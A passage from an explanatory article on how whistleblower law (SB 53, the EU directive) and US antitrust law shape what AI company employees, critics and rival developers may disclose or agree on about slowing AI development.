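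A 2016 federal law offers another exception. It protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

California went further with SB 53, the AI safety bill covered by OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin. Since January 2026 it has protected employees responsible for assessing or managing the most serious AI risks when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

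Evaluators, campaigners and journalists are not on that list. If an employee gave METR confidential information without permission, SB 53 probably would not protect them, however good their reasons. Most of what critics want to know, such as an engineer's opinion that a model needed another month of testing, isn't evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a crime. The law therefore protects rare emergency reports much better than the ordinary conversations that dialogue depends on.

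European law is somewhat broader. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. In limited cases it also protects people who go public, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

### What rival companies may agree

When critics ask an AI company to slow down, it usually answers that its rivals would overtake it. An agreement among the companies to slow down together would address this concern, but it may be illegal in the United States.

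The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other cooperation by its effects. Two AI developers may normally compare ways of testing whether a model deceives its users, because each remains free to release what it likes. Congress has also reduced the damages companies can face for joint research if they notify the government of it. But if the two developers promise each other not to release a stronger model before June, they are limiting what customers can buy.

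Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. A professional society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978 because competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

Past cases have given antitrust authorities reason to be suspicious of cooperation between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the leading American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay the technology. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Leading AI developers could similarly use a safety pause to protect themselves from a challenger.

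Each company can still slow down by itself, and Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. She also says it is socially and legally hard for companies to share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish. Anthropic's redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so the redactions may also keep useful safety lessons from those rivals.

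On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The case looks weak if it rests on public statements alone, because courts require evidence of an actual agreement and rivals can reach the same opinion separately.

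The plaintiffs' lawyers would therefore be interested in any private meetings. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei publicly called for them to coordinate on testing and auditing. Talks about standards are usually lawful, but a plaintiff could cite them as an opportunity to agree on more than standards. Companies that hold such talks should have a written agenda and a lawyer in the room, even though both make the conversation stiffer.

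Critics could also be implicated in an illegal agreement among companies. Separately asking five companies to delay their models is only campaigning, but if a campaigner tells each company that the others will wait provided it does too, a court might conclude that the five reached their agreement through those messages.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Altman is probably right that companies can compare tests without a waiver, but they would need much more protection to agree on a pause. In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

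In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued guidance saying that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement on AI would reassure companies that share test methods or report accidents to one another, but only a legal exemption or defence could stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve and supervise voluntary agreements between companies, and gives the participants a defence in antitrust cases. Because the act concerns national defence, it is uncertain whether it could cover an AI slowdown.

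Asking for legislation is much safer. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together, even for rules that would limit competition, and a law can slow every developer without any agreement between them. White wrote to the MPs that Amodei had just proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. In a private meeting, critics could ask a company's executives to support a particular bill in public. The company could lawfully agree, outsiders could check whether it kept its word, and the bill would bind its rivals too if it passed.
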